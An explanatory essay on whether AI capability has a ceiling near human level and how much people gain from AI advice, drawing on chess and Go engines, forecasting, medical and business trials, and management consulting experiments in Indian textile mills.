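A computer makes a cleaner experiment possible, because its owner can double its thinking time and leave everything else as it was. Chess is the best-documented case. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If one player is d points ahead, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

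1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Doubling the time a strong chess engine spends on each move typically adds about 60 Elo points to its rating in fast games. Under the Elo formula, it would then score about 59 per cent against the same engine with half the time, which could mean 18 wins and 82 draws in 100 games. If every doubling added the same amount, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the thinking time, would add 600 points and raise the expected score to 97 per cent.

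The gain per doubling shrinks as engines search more deeply. Two engines that hardly ever make a mistake draw nearly all their games, and extra thinking can't improve on a move that is already the best. The best engines are hundreds of rating points stronger than any human champion, so the returns to thinking became small only at a level well beyond the best people, even if the pattern looks like the ceiling that some people expect for intelligence in general.

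AI models that reason before they answer show a similar pattern. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which sets visual puzzles for AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3. The model solved 75.7 per cent of the puzzles on a limited budget and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing, so more than seven doublings of computing cut its errors roughly in half.

Training a better model differs from giving the same model more time. "Effective compute" measures the resources behind a model, counting better software as if it were extra computing power. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that multiplying it by ten improves an AI by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession, which works out to a little over a third of a standard deviation per doubling. He thinks the same increase would also allow three times as many copies,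 each running 1.25 times as fast.

The evidence for this is thin, as Greenblatt says. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and it scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the American law school admission test but only 0.5 higher on the SAT. On programming and mathematics contests, o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation above its predecessor, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Other comparisons give higher figures. The link between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, and the training of a Go program suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt also notes that exam scores may not measure how useful a system is at work.

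### The argument for a ceiling near the human level

François Chollet's March 2026 conjecture, which compares intelligence to a ball that can only get so round, depends on how he defines intelligence. He regards it as a "conversion ratio", how efficiently someone turns information into understanding. This ratio has an upper bound, whereas most people imagine intelligence as a quantity like height that could keep growing. A detective with three clues can draw every conclusion they support, but however clever she is, she can't draw conclusions that require a fourth.

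Chollet accepts that clever people haven't quite reached the bound. He also accepts that machines can think faster and remember everything, but says people already get most of these benefits from notebooks, computers and other tools. His argument concerns efficiency, though, and a system that can't become more efficient can still learn more by studying more. A perfectly efficient reader of a million papers will know things that an equally efficient reader of a hundred does not.

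The investor Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that reasoning fills the space between known facts and never produces new ones. He thinks machines can become extremely good at mathematics and programming, because that space is well behaved there and answers are easy to check. But most things that matter, he argues, come from complex systems, where the only way to learn more is to go and look.

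Smith adds that in chaotic systems, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error about the future. If an error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, making the measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. A better forecaster who uses the same measurements can't get past the limit those measurements set.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "irreducible error" to mean the error in a prediction that no amount of skill can remove. They believe that people are already close to this limit in many fields, and that chess, where machines far surpassed them, is unusual. They therefore made a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple software.

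### Forecasting as a test

The Brier score measures the squared distance between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance, given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an average error of 0.21, while a slightly worse one says 60 per cent and has an average error of 0.22. No forecaster can average less than 0.21 on such events, so the best possible forecaster is only about 5 per cent better than a good one.

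With differences this small, the weaker forecaster can easily win a tournament of a few dozen questions by luck. If every question were like this one, the better forecaster would need roughly 340 independent questions before her average lead reached twice its margin of statistical error.

AI systems have nonetheless improved quickly at forecasting. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament in which hundreds of people forecast future events. In 2026, an AI won the Cup. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have an advantage in forecasting that machines can't match, and they count against the strongest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

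A first place in the Cup doesn't settle the claim as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. The Cup covers many subjects besides geopolitics, and its winner beats individual entrants, whereas their claim was particularly about trained teams. They also said "meaningfully", and a first place doesn't show how large the lead was. An AI may win partly through diligence, because it can reconsider every forecast each morning while its human rivals are at work. The reason hardly matters to a client who wants good forecasts, but testing whether greater intelligence extracts more from the same news would require comparing the AI with a team that updated just as often, over several hundred questions.

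The lowest error forecasters can reach also depends on what they know. A pollster who interviews another 10,000 voters can predict an election better than anyone who relies on published polls. If AI makes information easier to collect and read, it could lower that minimum without being any better at drawing conclusions.

### What AI could add under a ceiling

This is close to Noah Smith's answer to Chollet on Noahpinion. Smith thinks machines might never surpass people by as much as people surpass dogs, but he still expects AI to raise productivity enormously for three other reasons. The first is that companies can copy it. Nobody knows how to raise the birth rate much, but a company can keep reinvesting its profits in more chips and robots as long as doing so makes money. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city.

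His second reason is that AI can absorb enormous amounts of data from a factory and suggest many small changes, each of which the factory can try immediately. This work would require speed and persistence more than brilliance. Many of the changes would fail, but if a firm could refine any production process five times as fast, its suppliers could too, and new products would arrive sooner throughout the economy. Smith expects lagging firms to gain most, because they could rediscover the tricks that their best competitors have built up over decades.

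The third reason is more speculative. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human language and made little progress. AI models then learned to use language well, even though nobody could state the rules. Smith suspects that other subjects work the same way, perhaps economics or the behaviour of plasma. He uses the term "cloud laws" for patterns that are real and useful but too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Chollet would answer that a group of people with good tools can manage whatever one person can't. Smith replies that members of a group have to put what they notice into words before anyone else can use it, and that these patterns would be lost in the process.

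Language is his only established example, and he presents the others as possibilities. Forecasting could help settle his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI systems steadily increased their lead over the best human teams on political questions, that would suggest people had missed patterns. Irreducible error would be the better explanation if the systems matched those teams and then stopped improving.

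### Slower staff and better researchers

Greenblatt has a more general argument against a ceiling at the human level. He imagines an AI company with as much computing power as OpenAI, but whose staff think a tenth as fast and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He believes it might progress a tenth as fast. By symmetry, a company whose staff thought ten times as fast, and were all as good as OpenAI's best, should progress at least ten times as fast. It would be a strange coincidence if the returns to better thinking ran out exactly at the level of today's researchers.

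This argument may fail because scarcity can do far more harm than abundance does good, as with the farm that loses its water. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, has pressed this objection. He argues that AI companies aren't at a random position. They pay very high salaries for good researchers, who constantly ask for more chips, which suggests that thinking and computing are both scarce now. Greenblatt's slow staff would never ask for more chips, because they couldn't write the programs to use the ones they had. Their company would lack thinking, while a faster one would lack experiments, so the two cases needn't be symmetrical.

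Davidson doesn't think this fully answers Greenblatt. Even slow researchers could set a computer to try thousands of designs automatically. Evolution, after all, produced intelligent animals by trial and error, with no thinking. He concludes that a limit on experiments might slow an automated company down, but probably wouldn't matter much before progress was ten times as fast as today.

He has also estimated what more capable AI researchers would add. He starts by asking how many ordinary researchers would speed up progress as much as one who is slightly better. In his illustrative example, improving researchers' ability by one standard deviation has the same effect as tripling their number, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that every further standard deviation multiplies the speed by 1.5, even beyond the ability of the best human.

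His central assumptions imply that a tenfold increase in the effective compute used to train AI researchers makes them progress four times as fast. He checked this using a survey in which people at AI companies estimated the effect of replacing median researchers with top ones, and Greenblatt's guess about how much effective compute that improvement requires. He got only 2.2 times. The two figures differ little for a single doubling of effective compute, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast with the first and 1.3 with the second. But after six tenfold increases, the speed-up is about 4,100 times with the first and about 113 with the second.

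A reader suggested to Davidson that an AI more intelligent than anyone before it would easily find many ideas that were almost impossible for everyone else. Such an AI would resemble Cunningham and Shetty's picker who reaches a higher branch, and returns to ability would be larger above the human range than within it. Davidson replied that one could in principle look for this effect among people by checking whether returns to ability rise as one approaches the very best researcher. He guesses that they do, in which case the figure of 2.2 would be too low.

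### Why human data run out

Greenblatt's median guess is that the first year after AI takes over all research at an AI company would bring six tenfold increases. At 1.2 standard deviations each, they would take an AI from near the top of a profession to about 11 standard deviations above its median. The best person in a profession of two million is only about 5 above. Finding someone at 6 would require searching about 500 Earths, each with a profession that size, and finding someone at 7 would require about 400,000, so no study of people could include anyone close to 11.

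Two rules can match for every living person and still differ widely at that distance. In the next table, the first rule multiplies output by 1.5 for each standard deviation, as in Davidson's example. The second is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 20 times the median person's output, adjusted to match the first at both ends of the human range.

| Standard deviations above the median | No ceiling | Ceiling at 20 |
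|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 14.5 |
| 11 | 86.5 | 18.4 |

Up to 5 standard deviations, the two differ by no more than about 10 per cent, and studies of research output are far too imprecise to detect a difference that small. At 11 standard deviations, the first is nearly five times the second. Greenblatt likewise doesn't expect returns to vanish immediately above the best AI researchers, since they seem to be much better than the median ones, but he thinks returns could still fall steeply a little further on.

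An AI's strengths and weaknesses will also differ from those of a very clever person. It may be far better than anyone at some parts of a job and only average at others, so its position on a scale made for people could be misleading even inside the human range.

The only direct evidence of what ability beyond the best people's adds comes from machines that already have it, and the clearest examples so far are in games. Greenblatt believes the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the strongest player from a billion Earths. But a Go program can play itself millions of times and get the result of each game within minutes, while a cancer researcher may have to wait years to find out whether one idea was right.

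## Trials of AI advice given to individuals

In most work, an AI would advise a person who then makes the decision. Randomised trials measure how much the advice helps. Researchers decide by chance who gets it, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the advice. If they also test the AI alone, they can estimate pass-through, the share of the AI's advantage over unaided people that they gain from its advice. Suppose trainee accountants find 50 per cent of the errors in a set of accounts, an AI finds 90 per cent, and trainees with its advice find 60 per cent. The advice closes 10 points of the 40-point gap between the trainees and the AI, so pass-through is a quarter.

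### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant built on GPT-4 and compared their revenues and profits with those of owners who didn't have it. The first draft describes 640 entrepreneurs, but a later summary by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard gives the number as over 300, so the final results may be based on fewer businesses.

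The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. Businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, and those that had been doing well may have done over 15 per cent better. The difference between these two effects is better established than the gain for the stronger businesses. If the groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of about 2.5 per cent, which is very hard to detect in the revenue of small businesses.

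The two groups of owners differed in which suggestions they chose to carry out, while differences in their questions or in the advice they got don't seem to explain the result. The weaker owners therefore went wrong when they judged the advice. Suppose the assistant tells two juice sellers to cut prices, advertise and buy a generator. One knows she loses customers during power cuts, so she buys the generator. The other cuts his prices, sells slightly more juice and earns less.

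A better adviser might have asked the second seller more about his business or left out the suggestion to cut prices, so the trial can't show whether weak performers would also lose from excellent advice. Nobody can calculate pass-through either, because the AI never ran a business. The assistant also didn't help make the changes, as the consultants hired by larger firms do.

### Doctors with GPT-4

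The best-known trial with doctors tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 American doctors to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half could use only the usual sources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

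After statistical adjustment, doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it. Doctors therefore gained about an eighth of the model's lead, although the margin of error runs from a small loss to a gain of 8 points, or half of that lead.

Goh and his co-authors suggested that the doctors may have written poor questions, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. They tested none of these explanations, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so we can't tell whether the doctors lost more through how they asked for advice or how they judged it.

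A second trial gave a better result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors chose tests and treatments for five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from thinking for longer. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, which reviews both trials, warns that differences in the tasks, the information available or the scoring could explain why only one succeeded.

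### Chatbots and the public

Patients know less medicine than doctors, so they have more to gain from good advice, but they may find it harder to describe a case. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to say what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

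The next table gives the share of cases in which each model or participant named at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second was about 26 points, and the drop from the second to the third was at least 34. The first drop came partly from how people asked. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 people supplied more later. The second drop came when people judged the answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly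 better than chance at picking the correct ones.

People who used a chatbot were no better at deciding what the patient should do than people who didn't, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. When tested alone, the models chose the right course of action in only 56 per cent of cases, so even a participant who always agreed with them would often have been wrong. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

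Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an AI model playing the patient. The simulated patient named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, far more often than people did, but 34 percentage points less often than models given the full description. So more than half of the loss occurred without a human in the conversation, although the simulated patient may have imitated the vagueness of real ones. Doctors clarify vague descriptions by interviewing patients, and a chatbot that asked better questions could recover some of the loss without any change in its users.

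The participants were also healthy and earned £2.25 for a task about someone else. A person who actually had a terrifying headache might read the answer more carefully, or might be too frightened to read it carefully.

### Radiologists and a second opinion

In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors, professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely each disease was. As Bean and colleagues summarise the result, radiologists with the AI did no better than those without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. The AI read the images itself, so nobody had to describe them to it, and the entire loss came from how the radiologists judged its estimates.

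Agarwal and his co-authors found that radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own and wrongly treated it as independent evidence. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, the second opinion adds less than it seems to. Patients' medical histories, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' assessments. Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to both.

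### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used AI in everyday care, where a tool has to fit into a busy day. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In an early version of Penda's AI Consult, officers had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda rebuilt the tool so that GPT-4o checked the notes as the officer typed and the result appeared as a colour. Green meant no concerns, yellow offered advice that the officer could ignore, and red opened a warning that the officer had to acknowledge before going on.

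*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. A randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic could see an AI tool's advice. For the others, the tool ran without showing its warnings, so the study could record which ones they would have received. Then 108 doctors checked the notes from a random sample of visits for errors, without knowing which officers could see the advice.

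In the first month, the advice had little effect. Officers finished 35 to 40 per cent of visits with a red warning unresolved, about the same share as among colleagues who never saw the warnings. Penda's managers thought most of the warnings were sound. They asked respected colleagues in each clinic to explain the tool, coached officers individually, and told each officer how their record compared with others'. The share of visits with an unresolved warning then fell to 20 per cent among officers who had the tool and stayed near 40 per cent among those without it.

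| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The ranges of uncertainty for the two periods overlap, so some of the difference in errors could be chance. Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, which means that coaching doesn't deserve all the credit. But the underlying model was the same in both periods, and the benefit seems to have grown because officers paid more attention to it. A manager who had judged the tool after four weeks might reasonably have cancelled it. (OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and some of its employees were among the authors.)

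### Better notes and the same patients

A larger test of the same tool ran from April to July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the true effect could be anywhere from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

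The officers' notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had used AI Consult. In another review, experts rated 92 per cent of 1,000 red warnings mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20 per cent of the warnings fully, 57 per cent partly and 23 per cent not at all. The experts thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28 per cent of cases.

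Officers were therefore receiving good advice and not using it, though the figures don't show whether they disagreed with it or lacked the time to act on it. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, such as the encouragement Penda had used earlier.

But even if the officers had followed every warning, patients' results couldn't have improved much on this measure, because most people who visit a clinic with a cough get better. Treatment failed for only about 20 in 1,000 patients without the tool, and for some of those 20 it would have failed whichever doctor they saw, for example because they didn't take their medicine. The trial's main estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool.

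### What reviewers of notes can miss

The Penda studies judged care mainly from written notes, which may be misleading. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, wrote a care plan for each patient, read an AI model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans. The doctor read the plans in random order, and the labels didn't show which one had been revised.

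After seeing the AI's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, and they said in 95 per cent of cases that the AI had helped them give better care. The doctors found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Three academic doctors reviewed the plans for 59 of these patients without meeting them. In their opinion, the revisions reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined the same patients found no clear improvement. Much of the disagreement seems to involve high blood pressure, whose long-term risks the academics may have understood better. Or the AI may have made the plans look better only on paper, in which case the improvements that reviewers found in Nairobi may also be partly in the paperwork.

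Much of the problem in Kano was the advice itself. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's choice as towards it. Workers could still have gained a great deal by following only the good recommendations, but they followed about a third of all recommendations and picked good ones only slightly more often than chance.

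Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether the model had simply lacked information. When they gave it the symptoms recorded by the doctor instead of those recorded by the health worker, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors'. Better questions would therefore not have helped very much in this case.

### Trials with newer models

Later models are better at diagnosis than the ones in most of these trials. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 found the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67 per cent of early emergency cases, compared with about 50 to 55 per cent for doctors.

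Some recent experiments also show people gaining far more from advice than Goh's doctors did. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes 42 orthopaedic doctors who diagnosed 40 cases, read suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then diagnosed the same cases again. Accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent among mid-career doctors and from 59 to 83 per cent among senior ones. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about each case twice. The doctors also didn't have to decide what to ask the model.

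In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an AI model diagnosed more cases correctly than either unaided students or the model alone. In Goh's trial, by contrast, doctors with GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. The rheumatology students must have recognised and rejected at least some of the model's mistakes.

How the AI presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that advice with step-by-step reasoning improved doctors' accuracy on radiology cases more than a standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses, neither of which improved it significantly. Doctors can check such reasoning, and an adviser can provide it without being any better at diagnosis.

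The gap between how well the AI does alone and how well people do with its advice seems to have narrowed in some tests on written cases. But none of these studies repeats an earlier one with only the model updated, so the narrowing could come from better models, better presentation or easier cases. None of the studies shows that patients recover more often.

### Turning advice into manual work

Laboratory work, unlike diagnosing a written case, requires manual skill. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors reported a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to carry out a series of basic procedures. Of these, 77 could use AI models from mid-2025 and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

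The trial had too few successes to show much about the size of the effect. A rough calculation suggests the results are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate or substantially reducing it. They are still evidence against the idea that a good adviser quickly makes almost any beginner competent. A beginner at a potter's wheel may understand every instruction and still ruin the pot, because the instructor can't put the feel of the clay into words.

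The result is consistent with a bottleneck in carrying out advice, but it doesn't show that this was the cause. Participants could also have asked the wrong questions or misread the answers. Nobody could test what the AI would have achieved alone, because it couldn't do the physical work.

### Learning from superhuman players

The advice in all these trials was at best somewhat better than a good professional's. Go and chess are the closest thing to a test of superhuman advice, because players have for years had advice far better than any human could give.

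Minkyu Shin and co-authors studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to judge each move against the alternatives. After the program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players began to make significantly better decisions. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties, so players were doing more than memorising the programs' favourite moves.

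This wasn't a randomised trial, and players who copy a program will score well when a similar program rates their play. But the improvement came soon after the programs appeared, and professionals had already had strong reasons to improve for decades. The improvement also shows that people can learn from an adviser whose best ideas are beyond any human expert.

Go makes learning from such an adviser unusually easy. The board contains all the information the program needs, so a player can't ask the wrong question. If a suggestion looks strange, the player can try other replies and see within seconds why they fail. The player can make the move without anyone else's agreement, and placing a stone takes no special skill.

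Even so, the best human Go players remain far weaker than the programs, because they can't consult them during a game and have to play from memory. A cheat who secretly copies all of a program's moves during a game plays exactly as well as the program. The value of superhuman advice in Go thus depends on whether a person only has to carry out each decision or has to learn to make it. In many jobs, people could get the full value of an AI's advice by doing what it tells them, but then they would no longer be using their own judgement.

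### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Lisa Schut and co-authors tried to teach people ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked inside the program for patterns that influenced its choices and were rare in human games. They kept only those that another AI could learn from examples, and collected positions in which each pattern mattered. Four leading grandmasters tried to find AlphaZero's move in such positions, then studied its moves in similar ones without any explanation in words. All four did better when they were tested again on new positions.

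The experiment had only four participants and no comparison group, so it can't provide a reliable estimate of the effect, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The selection also favoured ideas that were easy to teach and might have excluded patterns that no grandmaster could learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb. It does show that the best players can learn some ideas from a machine even if, as with Noah Smith's "cloud laws", nobody can put them into words.

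### Adding up the experiments

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

Whether people using an AI did better than either alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. People who know more than the AI seem to be better at recognising when it is wrong. The combination also tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating things such as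 text, though far fewer experiments covered creative tasks.

If this pattern continued, people would increasingly get in the way as AI improved. But this isn't yet an argument for a cap on the value of AI advice. The AI was 18 points ahead of people on the hotel reviews, and its advice helped them gain 14 of those points, a pass-through of nearly 80 per cent. They would have done better to let the AI decide, but its advice was still very valuable to them.

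A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, covers newer medical trials and still finds little randomised evidence that generative AI helps doctors with complex, open-ended reasoning.

### Why one level of advice can't reveal a cap

Almost all of these trials compare advice from one AI with no advice. To find a cap on how much people gain from better advice, researchers would have to give similar people advisers of different quality. Suppose three advisers would score 70, 80 and 90 per cent on their own, and people score 50 per cent without help. If people score 60, 65 and 70 per cent with the three advisers, each 10-point improvement in the adviser raises their score by 5 points, and there is no sign of a cap. If they score 60, 61 and 61 per cent, better advice has almost stopped helping them. A trial that tested only the first adviser would give 60 per cent in both cases.

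The Oxford study of chatbots comes closest to testing for a cap on the benefit of better models, because it included three models. Given the full description of a case, Llama 3 was the best at naming relevant conditions and Command R+ was the worst, but Command R+ did slightly better than Llama 3 in conversation with people. So being better at medicine didn't make a model a better adviser. But all three models scored above 90 per cent when working alone, and that range is too narrow to show whether there is a cap.

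Most participants also had very little time to learn. Members of the public used a chatbot for two cases, while Go professionals have studied with their programs for years. Penda's officers changed within weeks. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first check raised a serious concern fell from 45 per cent at the start of the study to 35 per cent by the end, which suggests that officers had begun to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. People who had used a tool for a year might also know which kinds of advice to trust.

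Longer use could also make things worse. Agweyu and colleagues mention the risk that clinicians who rely on automated reasoning will lose some of their skill, which would leave them less able to catch the AI's errors. A better AI would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones would probably be harder to spot.

A useful trial would give each of two similar groups of clinicians a different AI adviser for a year, one about as good as a specialist and the other much better. It would also test both advisers without clinicians, and measure patients' health as well as the quality of the notes. It would have to cover illnesses for which treatment often fails.

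## How organisations took up better methods

Most of the trials of AI advice tested people who could act on it alone. A factory owner also has to persuade managers, pay for changes and get workers to alter their habits, so more of the value of good advice can be lost after the owner receives it. Economists have measured this loss in factories, on farms and in hospitals. In most of these studies, the advice came from people and recommended methods that had already worked elsewhere.

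### Advice with and without help in Indian weaving mills

In 2008 Nicholas Bloom and several colleagues hired an international consulting firm to give free advice to 17 textile companies near Mumbai. The companies were large, with about 270 employees each, but poorly organised. Nineteen per cent of the workforce did nothing but check and mend faulty cloth, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. Most plants recorded their defects, but none had a standard way of acting on the records.

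The consultants spent a month studying each plant and then recommended changes, using a list of 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Six companies, chosen at random, got little more than this diagnosis. In the other 11, the consultants stayed for another four months to help managers make the changes. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) gives the share of the 38 practices each group used before the trial, soon after it and years later.

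| | Diagnosis and help | Diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 25% | 28% |
| 2011 | 60% | 40% |
| 2017 | 46% | 32% |

The diagnosis alone seems to have had some effect, since more than 100 other plants in the area, which got no advice, didn't change their practices on average between 2008 and 2011. But the plants that received only a diagnosis took up about a sixth of the practices they lacked, while those that also had help took up nearly half.

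The first results, published in 2013, showed that plants with help produced 9.4 per cent more than plants with only the diagnosis, and their total factor productivity rose by 16.6 per cent. Profit rose by an estimated 325,000 dollars per plant per year, which roughly doubled profitability. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's trial database, the consultants charged 75,000 dollars per plant, half their usual rate. Both groups had the diagnosis, so these gains measure only what the help added.

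The trial can't separate the effect of help in carrying out advice from the effect of more consulting, so it doesn't show that most of the value of advice depends on such help. Plants with help received 781 hours of the consultants' time on average, compared with 273 for those without. At its peak in 2010, the share of practices in use had risen by 38 percentage points with help and 12 without, or 4.9 and 4.4 points for every 100 hours of consulting.

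The consultants needed much of that time to win the directors' confidence. Many directors doubted the recommendations, so the consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and extended them once quality improved. J-PAL adds that companies had not adopted the most common practices earlier because they didn't expect them to be profitable, and often hadn't heard of the less common ones. So the consultants may have helped partly by persuading people, and only partly by providing extra labour.

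All 17 companies had also volunteered. The consultants telephoned 66 companies to offer free services. Of these, 34 were interested and 17 agreed to commit their senior managers' time. If all 17 had received the full help and adopted nearly half of the practices they lacked, and the other 49 had changed nothing, the 66 companies together would have adopted only about 12 per cent of the practices they lacked.

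### What survived nine years later

When the same team returned in 2017, the plants that had received help were still using far more of the practices than before the trial. The team's members had written down their predictions beforehand and had expected less of the improvement to last. The result also contradicted the common view at one leading consulting firm that such improvements last about three years.

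Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) report in the published version of the follow-up that these plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they had added a few others. Well over half of these losses came after a new plant manager arrived. Across all the plants, other practices lapsed because directors had less time for the factory or because the company decided the practices weren't worth the trouble.

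The practices that lasted were mostly those with a quick effect on quality or stock. The plants that began recording defects by type, clearing out old yarn or maintaining machines before they broke all kept doing so. Managers were more likely to give up wall charts, written procedures and daily meetings about defects. Dropping some of these was probably sensible, since consultants can recommend practices a particular factory doesn't need. A fall in the number of practices therefore overstates the loss of value.

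The plants that had received only the diagnosis lost two thirds of their smaller gain, while the others lost 40 per cent of theirs. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the practices support one another, so they are harder to keep up in a plant that adopts only a few. For example, a manager can't control stocks of yarn scientifically until someone records every delivery. The researchers also warn that, with so few companies, chance could explain the difference.

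The improvements spread easily within companies but hardly at all between them. Directors copied the new practices to their other plants, which had caught up with the original ones by 2017. The team found no company in the diagnosis-only group that said it had learned from the companies that received help.

By 2017 the companies that had received help had many more looms per worker than the others. The follow-up had no new output data, but the usual relation between looms and output implies that each worker was producing about 35 per cent more. Counting only the practices that had disappeared would miss this gain. The companies that had received help also went on to hire more consultants at their own expense.

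### A better way to cut footballs

Another group of economists offered companies in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes 30 million footballs a year, a single new tool, whereas the weaving mills had to change dozens of habits at once. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which a worker cuts from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Unlike hexagons, pentagons don't fit together without gaps, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent of the sheet when cutting them.

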